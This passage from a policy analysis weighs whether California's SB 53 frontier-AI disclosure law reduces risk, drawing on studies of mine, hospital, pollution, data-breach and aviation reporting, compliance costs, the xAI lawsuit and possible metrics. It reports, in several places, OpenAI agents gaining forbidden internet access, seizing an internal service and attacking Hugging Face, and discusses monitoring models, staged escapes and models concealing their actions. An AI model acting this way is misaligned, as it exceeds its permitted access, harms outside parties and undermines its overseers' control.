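Disclosure laws may work even if ordinary readers don't use the disclosures. Water suppliers improved although their customers had nowhere else to go, and mine owners improved after already public information reached a small professional audience. A disclosure duty can work through the people who must prepare the document, or through a few experts who read it for everyone else. Presentation can also overcome some inattention. *Digitizing Disclosure*, an experiment with Yelp and the City of San Francisco, found that showing hygiene scores on restaurants' Yelp pages cut diners' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent, and that a prominent warning cut them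 by a further 9 percent.

This reply defends some disclosure laws but not all of them, because someone still has to respond to the disclosure, even if it is only a manager who dislikes what the figures show. It also doesn't answer Ben-Shahar and Schneider's point about substitution, since a law can have a small good effect and still take the place of a better one.

### When the published numbers improve and the world does not

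New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how sick the patients were, but surgeons know things about their patients that databases don't record. A surgeon can therefore improve a published score by turning away risky patients, without operating any better. In one survey, 63 percent of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

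*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) compared elderly heart attack patients in the two states with those in the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994, including patients who did not have surgery. Surgeons can choose their patients, but hospitals have little control over who has a heart attack, so report cards could not change who was in this group.

Bypass patients in the two states became about 2 to 5 percent healthier relative to bypass patients elsewhere, as measured by their earlier hospital use, while heart attack patients as a whole did not. Surgeons performed more bypasses, but the entire increase was among less sick patients, who gained no clear health benefit. Among patients who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 percent. Deaths in this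 group rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis but did not change significantly in the other.

Dranove and colleagues found that the report cards did more harm than good over the first few years, the only period their study covers, even though more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals and benefited. When they looked only at patients who had surgery, as most earlier researchers had done, the report cards seemed to have cut deaths, the measure they published, by about one percentage point.

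Healthcare providers can improve their reported results by turning away sicker patients, and an AI company can similarly improve its results by choosing easier tests. Passing results in a safety report therefore don't necessarily mean that the model is safer.

The Toxics Release Inventory raises a different question, whether the reported numbers are true. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Industrial plants must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures. Reported releases fell by nearly half over roughly the first decade, and the inventory became a standard example of disclosure that works.

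But plants report their own releases and may estimate them rather than measure them. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that the monitors did not always show the large drops that plants reported. They also examined the first digits of the figures in both sets of data. In many kinds of real measurement, about 30 percent of figures begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 percent with a 9. The monitor readings for lead and nitric acid followed that pattern but the plants' reports did not, which suggests the reports were inaccurate.

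The inventory also covered plants across the country at once, which left no clean comparison group, and other pollution rules tightened in the same years. Some of the decline was surely real, but it is much less certain how much of it the inventory caused.

Of these policies, the inventory is probably the most similar to SB 53. Most releases in the inventory were legal, and the law relied on publicity to reduce them. SB 53 likewise sets no standard for the safety plans it requires. Mines, water suppliers, restaurants and workplaces, by contrast, already had to meet binding safety standards, and disclosure added pressure to comply. The estimates for mines and water therefore show what disclosure can add to regulation, but not what it can do where there is little regulation.

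### Telling people about data breaches

SB 53's incident reports have a closer counterpart in data-breach laws, which require a company to tell people when it has lost their personal information. States adopted these laws in different years, so researchers could compare states that had one with states that did not yet. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti made this comparison in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (2011), using identity theft reports that consumers filed with the Federal Trade Commission. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average. An early version of the study found a reduction of only about 2 percent, according to *State Data Breach Notification Laws* on Schneier on Security.

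Even the higher figure, 6.1 percent, implies only a small cut in identity theft overall. Breaches caused at most 35 percent of identity thefts with a known cause. If the same holds for thefts with an unknown cause, cutting breach-related thefts by 6.1 percent would reduce all identity theft by at most about 2 percent. The data may understate the effect, because people who receive a breach notice are more likely to check their accounts and report a theft they would otherwise have missed. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) describes the question of whether these laws are effective as "far from settled".

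Breach laws also differ in whether companies must notify regulators as well as consumers, whether individuals can sue, and how likely harm must be before a company has to disclose a breach. An average across all the laws could hide the effect of a strong one among several weak ones. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes research that treats these variations as separate policies and tests which ones work.

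A breach notice goes to customers, who have a reason to respond and can do so by freezing their credit or changing a password. An incident report under SB 53 goes to Cal OES in confidence. The people at risk do not receive it, and they could do little with it in most imaginable AI catastrophes.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

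The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing errors to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 the FAA transferred the work to NASA, which cannot punish them. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System still runs. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send NASA accounts of errors and near misses, and NASA removes their names.

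Immunity encourages reports from the people who know most about an error, who would otherwise have the strongest reason to hide it. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine the pilot or suspend the license, even if it learns of the violation in some other way. The protection does not cover crimes, aircraft accidents or pilots with a recent record of violations.

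Analysts make the reports useful. The system has received well over a million of them, most about events that hurt nobody. The analysts, who are experienced aviators, read the reports, group similar ones, call the reporter if something is unclear, and send alerts to the FAA or others who can fix a chart, a runway sign or a piece of equipment. Grouping the reports helps analysts tell whether a confusing instruction needs rewriting or one tired pilot misread it.

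Almost everyone in aviation considers the reporting system valuable, but no study has cleanly shown how many accidents it prevented. It started across the whole country at once, so there was no group of American pilots without it to use as a comparison. Over the same decades, airlines adopted ground-proximity alarms, collision-avoidance equipment, better simulators and better teamwork training, any of which could explain much of the fall in accidents. Fatal airline crashes were also becoming too rare to show the effect of any single change. The number of reports is not a clear measure of the system's effect either, because it is as ambiguous as a count of whistleblower complaints.

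SB 53 includes little of this design. The person who reports is usually the company itself, and reporting gives it no immunity. Cal OES can apparently pass reports to the attorney general, so a company might reasonably hesitate to volunteer a borderline case. Legislators may not want to give a large company the leniency that suits a pilot who misread a chart, because the company could use it to escape responsibility for a reckless test. They could still protect individual engineers who report, or bar penalties based solely on reports of harmless near misses. A small analysis staff would be easier to copy in principle, but it can't look for patterns in reports that companies have no duty to send.

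### Three conditions, and how SB 53 meets them

The successful policies had a clear measure, an audience able to act on it, and outcomes frequent enough to show whether anything had changed.

| Policy | What readers could see | Who could respond | How often the outcome occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine-safety records | Citations by federal inspectors | Investors and senior managers | Often |
| Drinking-water reports | Violations of legal limits | Suppliers' own managers | Often |
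| OSHA press releases | Violations and fines | Workers, where unions were strong | Often |
| Restaurant grades | One letter, from county inspectors | Diners | Inspections often; hospital admissions rarely |
| Surgery report cards | Adjusted death rates | Patients, but also surgeons choosing patients | Fairly often |
| SB 53 | Frameworks and test summaries, with no common scale | The attorney general if a company breaks a duty; otherwise people with informal influence | Never yet, at the scale the law calls catastrophic |

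SB 53 does worst on the first condition, because each AI company chooses its own thresholds and tests, whereas an A in a restaurant window means the same thing on every street. It also matters who produces the measure. Government inspectors wrote the mine citations, restaurant scores and OSHA violations, so a company could not improve them through better wording. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* drew a similar lesson from consumer products and energy, and favored combining industry's expertise with independent checks on industry's claims. SB 53 uses industry's expertise but lacks the independent checks.

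Customers and Cal OES are unlikely to force AI companies to change in response to SB 53's disclosures, but the companies' own employees might. OSHA's press releases worked where workers had bargaining power, and senior AI researchers have a great deal of it because they are scarce and rivals want to hire them. Many already say publicly that they worry about the risks. If a transparency report showed that a company had skipped a promised test, the company might have more to fear from upsetting its own staff than from upsetting anyone else. Nobody has shown that this happens, but it is more plausible than consumer pressure.

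However a law against catastrophes is drafted, its effect is hard to measure because catastrophes are rare. Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 percent a year and that SB 53 cuts it by 13 percent, the same proportion as the fall in mine injuries, to 0.87 percent. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need more than 80,000 years of data with the law, and as many without it, to detect the difference reliably. Foodborne illness is vastly more common, but the effect of restaurant grades on it is still hard to measure. A few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions, and Ho and colleagues found that sound methods could miss even a substantial effect.

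### What carries over to rare catastrophes

The percentages do not apply to AI, because the 13 percent fall in injuries came from thousands of mines where managers already knew how to recognize hazards such as an unsafe roof or a missing guardrail. AI companies still disagree about what makes a model dangerous, and a framework that protects well against one route to catastrophe may do nothing about another.

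A drop in small accidents does not necessarily mean a lower chance of a large one. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. An independent panel later found that the company had taken its improving injury rates as a sign that its refineries were under control. But slips and falls have little to do with the causes of explosions. An AI company could likewise reduce ordinary jailbreaks every year while making no progress against a model that conceals what it is doing.

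Some of the mechanisms probably apply to AI companies too. The water study suggests that having to measure and report a hazard can lead managers to fix it, even if no customer reacts. That would help most at companies that did little testing before, and least at those whose safety teams already had the results. The temptation to make results look better applies at least as much. Surgeons avoided difficult patients even though they faced only embarrassment, and some factories seem to have misreported their emissions even though they had fairly simple quantities to report. AI companies have more money at stake and more freedom over what to measure.

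Aviation's practice of learning from near misses may be the most useful one for the AI industry to adopt, because it allows learning before a disaster happens. Pilots report thousands of near misses. The AI industry had several in 2026 alone, including the Hugging Face breach, and SB 53 apparently required no report of any of them.

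## What the laws cost

SB 53's supporters say it costs little, which could make it worth having even if its effect is small. According to the California Senate's September 2025 floor analysis, the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, called the requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing".

Critics can make a serious case that the laws burden companies more than they appear to. The few people who can explain how a model might help someone make a pathogen are often the same people who should be testing for that risk. Agreeing on a framework's wording with lawyers takes them away from experiments. The company then files again in New York and Illinois, with different officials and deadlines. Its published documents may show rivals how it works. An established company has a legal department to handle these requirements, but a young competitor may not.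 In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer praised the three state laws but made part of this argument, writing that a patchwork of state rules would divert resources "that would be better invested in safety" (Lehane, 2026).

### Estimates of the paperwork

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, used leading language models to estimate how long a frontier developer would need to comply with New York's RAISE Act as it stood in June 2025. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) reports estimates of 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours for each later year. A full-time employee works roughly 2,000 hours a year, so even the highest estimate is equivalent to less than one and a half full-time employees.

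He had tried the method three months earlier, in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025). He told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at a regulated company and estimate how many hours compliance would take. One test case was a proposed federal rule requiring developers of advanced models to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. ChatGPT's estimate for the first year was 280 hours, Grok's was 380 and Claude's was 1,140.

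Rinehart took results like these as a sign that official estimates are too low. But ChatGPT's figure was lower than the official one, and nobody could compare any of the four figures with an actual cost because the rule was only a proposal. A language model prompted to act as a compliance officer has no records of hours worked, so its estimate depends on assumptions about what the hypothetical company already does. That may be why three models' estimates for the same rule differed fourfold. Rinehart himself calls the estimates "heroic" and offers them as a gut check.

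Official figures are not much more reliable. Rinehart cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office review that found one federal paperwork estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. He also repeats an outside guess that the proposed federal rule would cost each company $570,000 to $815,500 a year. The guess came from the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, who had no obvious expertise in frontier AI.

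Another problem with the RAISE estimates is that they describe a law no state has put into force. The text Rinehart summarized included regular third-party audits and a ban on deploying unreasonably risky models, but the final act has neither. SB 53 also has some duties that his summary does not mention, such as regular reports on internal use. His estimates of hours are themselves guesses, and they are probably too high for SB 53, though that is also a guess.

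They are still enough to show the scale. California's economists assumed about $100 an hour for lawyers when they costed a recent privacy rule, so $200 an hour leaves generous room for overheads:

1,070 × $200 = $214,000

2,810 × $200 = $562,000

A company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest subject to the full duties, would spend about 0.04 to 0.11 percent of its revenue on compliance in the first year and $56,000 to $320,000 a year after that.

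### What California spends

The state's own costs are easier to find. The governor's 2026–27 budget proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The budget also proposed eight positions for the Department of Justice, at $2.2 million in the first year and $2.1 million a year afterwards. As of March 2026, legislators had not decided on either request.

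Two of the 1,914 positions proposed for Cal OES is a small staff for checking what the world's leading AI companies send in. The Justice Department had already asked for eight positions in August 2025, according to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, when the bill still required it to receive incident reports and audit summaries. Legislators then gave the incident reports to Cal OES and dropped the audits, but the department still requested eight positions. That could leave its staff more time for enforcement, or it could mean that the number was never closely based on the workload.

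The two requests total about $2.8 million for the first year. If eight companies each spent the lowest amount above, they would spend $1.7 million in total on complying with the law, less than California would spend on running it.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose instead that eight large developers each spend the top figure of $562,000, which makes about $4.5 million in total. To cover that cost, the law must prevent at least $4.5 million in expected losses a year. For a catastrophe that does $1 billion in damage, roughly the smallest that qualifies under the law's property test, the yearly probability would have to fall by

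$4.5 million / $1 billion = 0.0045,

or 0.45 percentage points.

This bar is higher than it sounds. If the chance of such an event is 1 percent a year, SB 53 would have to cut that chance almost in half. With the 1.9 percent reduction from the earlier example, the law would prevent an expected loss of only $189,000 a year.

The economic case therefore depends on larger catastrophes. The table shows what share of the risk the law would have to remove to pay for itself, assuming each catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. The last row represents a million deaths, valued at $10 million each, somewhat less than the figures U.S. agencies use for a life saved.

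| Loss from the catastrophe | Company paperwork only: $4.5 million a year | Paperwork and California's spending: $7.3 million a year | With expensive new safeguards: $100 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 45% | 73% | More than all of it |
| $100 billion | 0.45% | 0.73% | 10% |
| $10 trillion | 0.0045% | 0.0073% | 0.1% |

If the laws reduce the risk of a catastrophe by 1.9 percent, their benefits exceed the cost of the paperwork once the catastrophe would cost more than about $24 billion. Including the state's spending raises that threshold to about $39 billion. A disaster on the scale of a pandemic, if AI could cause one, would easily exceed either amount.

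This test may be too easy to pass. When the possible loss is $10 trillion, almost any inexpensive safety law passes, provided that it reduces the risk at all. If SB 53 has no effect, the size of the catastrophe makes no difference. The law could also increase the risk. If pulling safety staff away from experiments raised the yearly chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe by one in a million, the expected loss would be $10 million a year, more than twice the cost of the paperwork. Whether the law makes models slightly safer or slightly more dangerous could therefore matter more than a tenfold error in the estimate of hours.

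Even if lawyers did none of the work, 2,810 hours would divert about 3 percent of a 50-person safety team's time over a year. That average may understate the burden, though, because the hours would fall mostly on a few specialists, often just before a release, when the company needs them most.

### Paperwork and real safeguards

OpenAI's complaint of "great cost and delays to frontier research" was about the security measures it adopted for training and evaluating models after its agents broke into Hugging Face, not about the laws. These measures took "substantial engineering work" and a meaningful amount of computing power, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, who reports no dollar figure. OpenAI also paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security controls.

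Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open* that the company isolated its research workloads more strictly, monitored models more closely when they used tools in training and tests, and wrote clearer rules for when staff must escalate a concern. For Astra, it also began monitoring everything the model did, including its written reasoning, and required an alignment evaluation before wider internal use.

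SB 53 does not prescribe any of these measures, but it may still be partly responsible for them. The law obliges large developers to follow their own frameworks, and Lehane writes that OpenAI's framework requires it to slow or stop work it cannot sufficiently safeguard. But OpenAI's agents had just attacked another business, which gave the company plenty of other reasons to act.

Critics and supporters who attribute better monitoring to SB 53 have to count both the cost of that monitoring and the accidents it prevents. The figure of $562,000 per company leaves out that cost, so supporters who credit the law with better monitoring cannot cite that figure as the law's full cost.

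The sponsors' claim that the duties are minimal also weakens their case that the law improves safety. If compliance costs little because companies already wrote frameworks and tested their models, the law leads to very little new activity and should add very little safety.

A disclosure rule that costs little to comply with can still prompt expensive changes. The mine-safety rule only repeated public records, yet it raised labor costs at the affected coal mines by about 0.9 percent of revenue. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the same share would be $4.5 million a year, eight times the top paperwork estimate for one company. If SB 53 works in a similar way, most of its cost will be in engineering budgets, and that spending would be a good sign that companies were making changes in response to the law.

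### Duplication across three states

If a developer had to do all the work separately for California, New York and Illinois, the top estimate would triple to about $1.7 million per company, or $13.5 million for eight companies. The real figure should be much closer to the cost of complying in one state, because a developer can largely use the same framework and transparency report in all three.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws "substantially harmonized" and says they amount to a de facto national standard. Morrison Foerster likewise thought New York's amendments could ease compliance across states.

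OpenAI's position has moved in the same direction. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) warned Governor Newsom against creating a "CEQA for AI innovation", a reference to the California environmental law that made housing much harder to build. It asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the EU's code of practice. California made only a narrow allowance, for federal rules on incident reports. Eleven months after that warning, Lehane was urging other states to copy the core elements of the three laws, which he said included independent audits.

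Some costs do add up from state to state. New York requires large developers to renew a disclosure statement every two years and to pay a share of the regulator's budget, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. If New York's office cost as much as California's two requests, and eight companies split the bill equally, each would pay about $350,000 a year, which is comparable to the cost of the paperwork. Illinois also charges developers, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), and will require the yearly audit from 2028.

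The audit will probably cost more than the forms. In *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argued that mandatory audits would "create inflexible compliance costs without increasing safety". It is likely right about the costs, but the claim about safety is doubtful because an auditor can find broken promises that outsiders cannot. Of all the duties in the three laws, the audit is the one where spending more would plausibly increase safety.

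### Do the laws protect incumbents?

Compliance costs usually favor big companies, because writing a framework takes about as long for a small developer as for a large one. The $562,000 cost is 0.11 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and about 0.006 percent for one with $10 billion. The $500 million revenue threshold deals with most of this problem.

The computing threshold also limits the burden by restricting the laws to companies that train frontier models. These companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more, according to the sponsors of SB 53. Even on a $100 million training run, the highest paperwork estimate would add less than 0.6 percent to the cost, so a start-up that could afford to train the model could also afford the framework.

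Darren Kimura's "moat" warning, which Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, was about the stronger rules OpenAI had proposed, and it is more convincing as an objection to those rules than to the current ones. Kimura said that extra teams, technology and review committees all slow development, and constant monitoring of models in training would cost far more than a yearly document. If California adopts such rules, the level of the revenue threshold will matter much more than it does now.

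Lobbying is an ambiguous clue to who expects to benefit. The technology industry fiercely opposed Illinois's bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the opposition, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). They may have wanted to burden their rivals, but they may equally have thought the audits useful or too cheap to fight over. CCIA, meanwhile, complained that SB 53 concentrates on large developers although small ones can build models that are just as risky. The industry's case about incumbency is not very coherent, because it objects both to sparing small companies and to burdening them.

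### Trade secrets and xAI's lawsuit

The trade-secret objection has reached court over a different California law, AB 2013, which requires companies that offer generative AI to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data. It took effect on the same day as SB 53 and applies retroactively to models released since 2022. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, while OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries, according to Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law*.

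xAI argues, among other things, that the state is taking its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. The Supreme Court accepted in 1984 that a trade secret can be property. A court deciding whether a regulation takes that property will weigh the economic damage, the rule's public purpose, and whether the company could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that xAI can show much damage. A company can reveal that it filters its training data without revealing how.

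In early March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continues. xAI had to show that it was likely to win, but he saw only a "distinct possibility" that it would (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026). He criticized the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). Groups supporting California say xAI has since complied without apparent harm to its business (Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, 2026). That is some evidence that fears about trade secrets are exaggerated, at least for summaries this general.

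SB 53 is safer than AB 2013 on this point. Hattingh argues that the public has a stronger interest in avoiding mass deaths than in knowing about training data, and that SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets, which AB 2013 does not. CCIA objected that companies must still justify their redactions, but writing a sentence of explanation is a small burden if it keeps the secret. The redactions are a greater burden on readers, because they may remove the most useful information.

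xAI's other main argument could do more damage. It says that AB 2013 forces the company to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. Courts generally let governments require businesses to disclose "purely factual and non-controversial" information without much scrutiny. Sokhansanj explains that xAI wants judges to limit this leniency to rules against deceptive advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. Safety frameworks are neither, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act would both be in question. Legal experts worry about the wider consequences even if xAI loses, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, since an appeals court could uphold this law for reasons that undermine others.

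SB 53 may even be more vulnerable to this challenge than the training-data law. Unlike the factual question of where a dataset came from, whether a model could materially contribute to a catastrophe is a judgment on which experts disagree, and a judge might not consider a compulsory statement about that risk uncontroversial. The right to redact trade secrets would not help against that argument. xAI argued its case before the federal appeals court on November 18, and the court had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

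### Moving away, slowing down or staying small

Heavy regulation can also drive companies out of a state. CCIA predicted that New York's 2025 bill would force many openly shared AI projects to shut down or leave the state. Legislators replaced that text before it took effect, so the prediction was never tested. Companies would gain little by leaving under the current act, which applies to models they deploy in New York, wherever they build them.

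A developer would gain just as little by keeping its revenue below $500 million. Turning away 1 percent of its sales would cost it about $5 million, roughly nine times the highest estimate of what a year's paperwork costs. A company just below the threshold in December might delay an invoice until January, but a fast-growing one would cross the threshold the next year anyway.

Staying below the computing threshold is more feasible, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computing. Deliberate avoidance would also be hard to detect, because an outsider cannot tell whether a developer used less computing to avoid the law or to save money.

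OpenAI's pause on Astra delayed internal work, but the security problem that prompted it would have existed without SB 53. Stronger laws could have larger effects. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot initiative for a state commission that could delay some increases in AI capability and fine companies up to 20 percent of their California revenue. It expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, at least several times what the state planned to spend on SB 53. Companies would pay most of this through fees and penalties. Even under this proposal, the office was uncertain whether companies would change their research or investment in California.

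## What outcomes would test the laws

SB 53 costs little enough that almost any real cut in the risk of a very large catastrophe would justify it, so the main question is whether it cuts that risk at all. It could take centuries to find out by waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens.

### Why counting catastrophes cannot settle it soon

Suppose the law halves the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which would be a remarkable success for a disclosure law. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is then

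without the law: 0.99^10 ≈ 0.904

with the law: 0.995^10 ≈ 0.951

Dividing the second figure by the first gives a likelihood ratio of 1.05, so a decade without a catastrophe is only 5 percent more probable if the law works than if it does nothing. Someone who began the decade 50 percent sure that the law works should end it 51 percent sure. They would need more than 450 years without a catastrophe to reach odds of ten to one that it works. If the law cuts the risk by only 1.9 percent, as in the earlier example, the ratio after ten years is 1.002.

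A catastrophe would also be weaker evidence against the law than it might seem. The chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 9.6 percent without the law and 4.9 percent with it, so an undecided observer's confidence that the law reduces risk should fall only from 50 to 34 percent. An inquiry into what the company had known and reported beforehand would be far more informative than the disaster itself.

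### Eight outcomes worth measuring

Researchers can instead measure outcomes that happen often and fall between the law and a catastrophe. Eight such outcomes can be roughly ordered from the text of a framework to what companies and officials do. The earlier ones are easy to observe but far removed from any harm, while most of the evidence on the later ones is inside companies or Cal OES.

**Complete and specific frameworks.** Anyone can read these frameworks, and Zhu mentions a public monitor, the Midas Project's AI Policy Watchtower, that logs edits to them, including unannounced ones. A scorer should count the commitments that an outsider could catch the company breaking, such as a numerical limit or a test with a deadline, because length is a poor measure of quality.

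**Kept commitments.** Only a company's staff and records can show whether it does what it promised, at least until Illinois's auditors start work in 2028. The percentage of promises kept is misleading on its own because a company can raise it by promising less. A company that keeps 16 of 20 precise promises scores 80 percent. If it then deletes the ten hardest and fulfills the other ten, it scores 100 percent despite keeping six fewer promises.

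Cal OES and the company have the dates needed to measure the **time from incident to report**, but the result depends on which event starts the count. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach eight weeks after its staff first noticed forbidden internet access, ten days after the attack began, and one day after staff linked the agents to the attack. SB 53's deadline runs from discovery, so a company that is slow to notice incidents can still report every one on time.

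The **capture rate** was zero or one out of seven for the known incidents of 2026. A proper calculation needs the companies' own incident logs, because a rate based on known incidents can rise simply because companies stop volunteering incidents they have no duty to report. The definition of an incident also has to stay fixed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes events that could have caused harm as well as those that did, whereas SB 53 mostly requires actual harm.

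The number of reports is the figure Cal OES is most likely to publish, and it is the easiest to misread. It is the product of three things:

reports = incidents × share detected × share of those reported

Suppose companies have 40 incidents in one year, detect a quarter of them and report half of those they detect, so Cal OES receives 5 reports. The next year they have 30 incidents, detect half and report 80 percent of those they detect, so Cal OES receives 12. Reports more than double even though incidents fall by a quarter.

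Counting the failures that recur after staff have found them is a better way to tell whether a company learns. In July, OpenAI's staff blocked the weaknesses that had let agents take over an internal service and resumed testing. Four days later, the agents began their attack on Hugging Face. Companies hold most of this information and could lower the count by classifying every failure as new or by running fewer tests. An outsider should therefore decide what counts as a repeat and divide the number of repeats by the hours of agent testing.

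One outcome that would test the laws is whether companies delay or change releases because of a safety finding. The evidence is in test results and the minutes of launch meetings. Companies have a reason to attribute a delay to caution even when it had another cause. An absence of delays is also hard to interpret, because the models may have been safe or nobody may have looked for a problem.

**Security improvements.** Outside testers could stage escapes and thefts, then record how many the company stopped and how quickly. Results from different years would be hard to compare because the attackers also improve. If a company stops 70 percent of staged escapes in both 2026 and 2027, its defenses may have improved a great deal, because the 2027 model is probably better at escaping. Testers would need to use the same older model each year to measure the change in defenses.

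**Action by the state on what it receives.** California has acted quickly, but that does not by itself show that SB 53's reports were useful. Newsom signed State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on September 18, requesting advice on adding loss-of-control incidents to the reporting duty, on independent verification of company filings, and on a "kill switch" for frontier models. The order cited "revelations" about people trying to make bioweapons and agents hacking other companies as justification, and it mentioned no report filed under SB 53.

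The advice came back two months later. It recommends that the state set baseline standards itself, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The agency that wrote the advice consulted Cal OES, but only officials know whether confidential filings influenced the recommendations. A study that simply counted state actions would credit SB 53 even for those prompted by news reports.

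### Comparing companies and dates

The simplest study would compare the same companies before and after SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its baseline should come from well before that date, because companies started preparing early. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks during 2025. If some of them did so because they expected the law, a December 2025 baseline would already include part of the law's effect.

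AI also changed too much for a simple before-and-after comparison. Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of coding tasks agents could reliably finish had grown in a year from under 10 minutes of a programmer's time to about half an hour, and models have kept improving since. More capable agents cause more incidents and give companies more reason to be careful, with or without a law.

Comparing covered companies with uncovered ones would remove trends that affect both groups, as in the difference-in-differences studies of mines. But there are very few companies. Suppose a researcher ranks five covered and three uncovered companies by how much they improved. If coverage made no difference, the three uncovered companies would be equally likely to occupy any three of the eight places, and there are

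8! / (5! × 3!) = 56

ways to choose those places. The best possible result for the law is that every covered company improved more than every uncovered one. Chance alone would produce that once in 56 times, so the one-sided p-value (the probability of a result at least this favorable if the law did nothing) cannot be lower than 1/56, or about 0.018.

The Future of Life Institute's company ratings can illustrate the problem because they include five American companies and three Chinese ones. Here we treat the American companies as covered by the law and the Chinese ones as uncovered. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the average overall score fell by 0.08 points for the American companies and 0.30 for the Chinese ones, a difference of 0.22 in the law's favor. The American company did better in 13 of the 15 possible pairings of an American company with a Chinese one, and both exceptions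 involve xAI. A ranking at least this favorable to the law would occur by chance 4 times in 56, or 7 percent of the time, which misses the usual 5 percent standard.

A researcher who tested all eight outcomes would need stronger evidence for each, since one of the eight tests may succeed by chance. A common correction divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.6 percent here, and even a perfect ranking could not meet that threshold. Zhu faced the same limit when comparing three revisions that companies explained in prose with five that they explained in itemized changelogs. The share of silent changes differed by eight percentage points, but a test over the same 56 arrangements could not distinguish that difference from chance.

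A low p-value also would not show that the law was the cause. American and Chinese developers differ in their customers, their governments and much else. An uncovered company might copy a good practice that the law had prompted at a covered one, which would hide a real effect.

Researchers could also compare companies just above the $500 million revenue threshold with companies just below it. The OSHA study of press releases used this method, but OSHA had many fines near its cutoff, and there may not be even one comparable pair of frontier developers near California's. The comparison would also test only the heavier duties that apply above the threshold, because smaller frontier developers must report incidents too. A change to the computing threshold could be more useful. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would lower it tenfold, and researchers could measure the newly covered companies before and after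 the change if they collected baseline data before the bill passed.

### Why the staggered dates help less than they seem to

States adopted data-breach laws at different times, which helped researchers study them, but a frontier developer typically writes one safety framework for the whole country. When New York's act takes effect on January 1, 2027, the companies it covers will already have been following California's law for a year, so New Yorkers can't serve as a comparison group that used models made without a safety framework.

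The dates are more useful to researchers where the laws impose different duties. The reporting deadline will fall from 15 days to 72 hours in 2027, so researchers could check whether companies then notice and escalate incidents sooner. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, so researchers could also ask employees of the same company in San Francisco and New York whether they know how to report a danger. If the California employees knew more, SB 53's required notices might be the reason. But if the company sent the same notice to both offices, the survey would find no difference even if the notices worked.

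Illinois's audits are the closest thing to a new experimental treatment. They begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The first round will probably reveal more about compliance after two years of SB 53 than about the effect of auditing. If auditors find that companies have kept nearly all their commitments, the fear that nobody complies will look exaggerated, though companies may tidy their records in late 2027 because they know the auditors are coming. Later rounds could show whether companies fix the problems auditors find.

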